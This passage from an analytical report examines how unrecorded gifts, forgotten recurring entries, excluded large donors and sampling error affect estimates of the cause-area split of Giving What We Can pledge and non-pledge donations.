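| Over $25,000 | 182 | $10.95 million | under $0.01 million |

The two groups that recorded more than $5,000 gave 87% of the recorded money, and their totals need almost no correction. Nearly all of the money missing from the records comes from people who recorded little or nothing.

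The previous evaluation compared what respondents said they had given with what they had recorded, and assumed that everyone else had the same gap. That method gave a coefficient of 128% for 2021, and gives 132% when applied to the 2023 answers. The newer evaluation's coefficient is therefore lower mainly because the method changed, and pledgers' record-keeping has probably not improved.

Whitfield's method assumes that missing and false entries cancel out among people who didn't answer the survey. Pledgers who had recorded nothing have no false entries, so the method in effect assumes that every non-respondent in this group gave nothing. If one in ten of these non-respondents had given $4,760, the missing total would rise by about $2.3 million and the survey's estimate would go from 115% to about 124%.

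A few respondents also have a large influence on the result. In the group that recorded up to $5,000, 14 people corrected their figures, raising their combined reported giving from $27,900 to $182,540. Because the method scales up their answers, one forgotten gift of $50,000 among them would add about three percentage points to the 115%. Whitfield accepts that repeating the survey could produce a much higher or lower number. The corrected figures are self-reported too, and people may overstate their giving when they report it to the organisation they made their pledge to.

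Evidence from outside the organisation could reduce this dependence on a few answers. CEARCH, a research group that has assessed Giving What We Can's cost-effectiveness, recommends using data on comparable groups of people to estimate the recording coefficient for Trial Pledges. For a sceptical estimate, Whitfield uses 100%, assuming that exaggerated records make up for missing ones.

The coefficient corrects the total but doesn't show which causes the missing money went to. It does limit how wrong the shares could be. Suppose global health received $45 of every $100 recorded, and pledgers gave another $14 without recording it. Global health's true share would be between 39.5% (45/114), if it received none of the $14, and 51.8% (59/114), if it received all of it. Both extremes are unlikely. If between a quarter and two-thirds of the unrecorded money went to global health, its true share would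 be between about 43% and 48%.

At 132%, the share would be between 34% and 58%. Even 58% is below the 65% recorded for 2020–2022, although that earlier figure also excludes unrecorded giving.

Missing gifts could distort a small cause's share the most, relative to its size. A cause with 10% of recorded donations could have a true share of anywhere from 9% to 21%. Whitfield's evaluation treats unrecorded gifts as only half as likely as recorded ones to reach highly effective charities, because pledgers who don't use the platform may disagree with the organisation about which charities those are.

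The data on donations from people without a pledge has a different gap. Until Giving What We Can separated from its parent organisation, Effective Ventures, in 2024, its database missed gifts of shares, gifts through payroll and gifts from donor-advised funds. Whitfield used the share of such gifts after the separation to estimate that total non-pledge donations were 108% of the recorded amount. If that is right, the missing gifts could change any cause's share of non-pledge donations by at most seven percentage points.

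### Forgotten and vague entries

Around 20% of the pledge donations used in the 2023–2024 evaluation came from recurring entries, which nobody had verified. Pledgers with only recurring entries for 2023 were considerably less likely to answer the accuracy survey, and Whitfield thinks some of them very probably give less than recorded. Some records are certainly too high. Four pledgers who had recorded between $5,000 and $25,000 corrected their donations, lowering their combined total from $42,310 to $31,760.

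Pledgers who stop a recurring donation may forget to update their records. If someone set up a monthly gift to a malaria charity in 2016 and stopped paying in 2020, the database could still have counted it as global health giving in 2024. Because early pledgers gave mostly to poverty charities, this error probably makes global health's recorded share too high. If half the recorded recurring money was never given, which is a pessimistic assumption, and all the false entries named global health charities, the cause's share would be 39% instead of 45%. If they all named charities in other causes, it would be 50%.

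Whitfield's team removed some of these errors by excluding gifts to programmes that had already closed, because it suspected these gifts were forgotten recurring entries. This method doesn't identify forgotten entries for charities that are still operating.

The organisation has since introduced a better safeguard, which includes a recurring entry in the database only if the pledger has confirmed it within the past 12 months. The 2023–2024 figures predate this rule, so they will be harder to compare with later ones. The rule will remove forgotten entries, but also real gifts from people who ignore the request to confirm them. A fall in recorded giving to long-established health charities could therefore be partly due to the new rule.

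Other entries couldn't be classified because they recorded payments into donor-advised funds or named no charity. The evaluation's totals suggest that these and the gifts to closed programmes made up about 5% of pledge money. Depending on how much of that money went to global health, its share would be between about 43% and 48%. Donor-advised funds are a small problem in these data, but they would matter more if the breakdown included the largest donors, who may well use them more.

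### The largest donors

Whitfield's reason for excluding pledgers who gave more than $1 million a year was unrelated to the causes they supported. The evaluation was meant to measure how much giving the organisation had brought about, so the team surveyed 29 major donors. Only two respondents gave more than $1 million a year, and both said that Giving What We Can had not affected how much they gave. Several others at that level didn't answer, and Whitfield excluded the whole group to be cautious.

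The rule for excluding donors could affect the breakdown by cause as much as any of the reporting errors. One pledger recorded about $7 million in 2023, more than the $6.2 million combined from all 18 major donors who remained in the data, so the rule very probably excluded that person. Adding $7 million to global health would raise its share of pledge donations for 2023–2024 from 45% to about 50%, while adding it to any other cause would lower that share to about 41%.

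The case for excluding very large donors has since weakened. In the summary for 2025, Whitfield reports that several pledgers who now give at least $1 million say Giving What We Can affects how much they give. If these donors are put back into the data, each cause area's share could change sharply even if no donor has changed which causes they support.

Whitfield excluded donors without a pledge who gave roughly $140,000 or more in a year. Five of the nine large donors surveyed replied, and only one of them said the organisation had increased their giving, by about $4,000. The team also excluded two anonymous donors it couldn't contact, who gave about $600,000 and $10 million in 2024.

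The $10 million was the gift to the Giving Green Fund. Adding it to the remaining $23.5 million would bring climate's share of non-pledge donations to at least 30% and reduce every other cause's share by about three-tenths, so a cause with 40% of the money would fall to 28%.

The gift belongs in a breakdown of where all the dollars went, but leaving it out gives a better idea of what most people who use the platform choose. Otherwise, one person's decision would outweigh thousands of others.

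### Thirty recipients for a fifth of the money

The 30 recipients chosen at random to represent all those outside the top 100 received $834,504. They stand for 22.2% of all pledge money, or nearly $15 million, so each dollar they received represents about $18 of pledge money.

Judgements about how to classify individual charities therefore have large effects. Suppose that one of the 30 charities received $100,000 and works on both global health and animal welfare. It would account for 12% of the sample's money, and reclassifying it from one cause to the other would shift 2.7 percentage points of all pledge donations. Whitfield acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with some of the classifications.

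Random sampling adds further error, because a different sample would have produced a different mix of causes. If half of the smaller recipients' money goes to one cause, a sample of 30 recipients gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way on that cause's overall share. The real margin is probably wider, because a few of the 30 may have received most of the sample's money.

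The sample may also overrepresent mid-sized charities and underrepresent very small ones. Larger recipients were more likely to be selected, and the team then seems to have given them more weight again when adding up the results, although recipients selected this way should normally count equally. This would bias the cause-area shares only if very small charities tend to work on different causes from somewhat larger ones. That is possible, since very small charities probably include many local groups that pledgers support directly.

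The same method works much better for non-pledge donations. The 30 randomly chosen recipients received $1.2 million and are used to represent only about 7% of the money, so reclassifying a recipient of $100,000 would move a cause's share by 0.6 percentage points.

### Giving that would have happened anyway

Much of the debate about Giving What We Can's evaluations concerns how much giving the organisation caused. Whitfield's best guess is that it caused about a third of pledge donations. That estimate relies on pledgers' guesses about what they would have given if they had never encountered it, and on an admittedly arbitrary assumption that it influenced people who didn't answer half as much as those who did.

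Doubts about how much Giving What We Can influenced donations do not affect where the money went. Someone who would have given $5,000 to a malaria charity without a pledge still gave $5,000 to global health. Even if the estimate of the organisation's influence were wrong by half, each cause's share of recorded donations would stay the same, apart from the effect of excluding large donors.

The doubts matter to anyone who wants to know how much extra money each cause received because of the organisation, since Whitfield applies the same estimate of influence to all causes.
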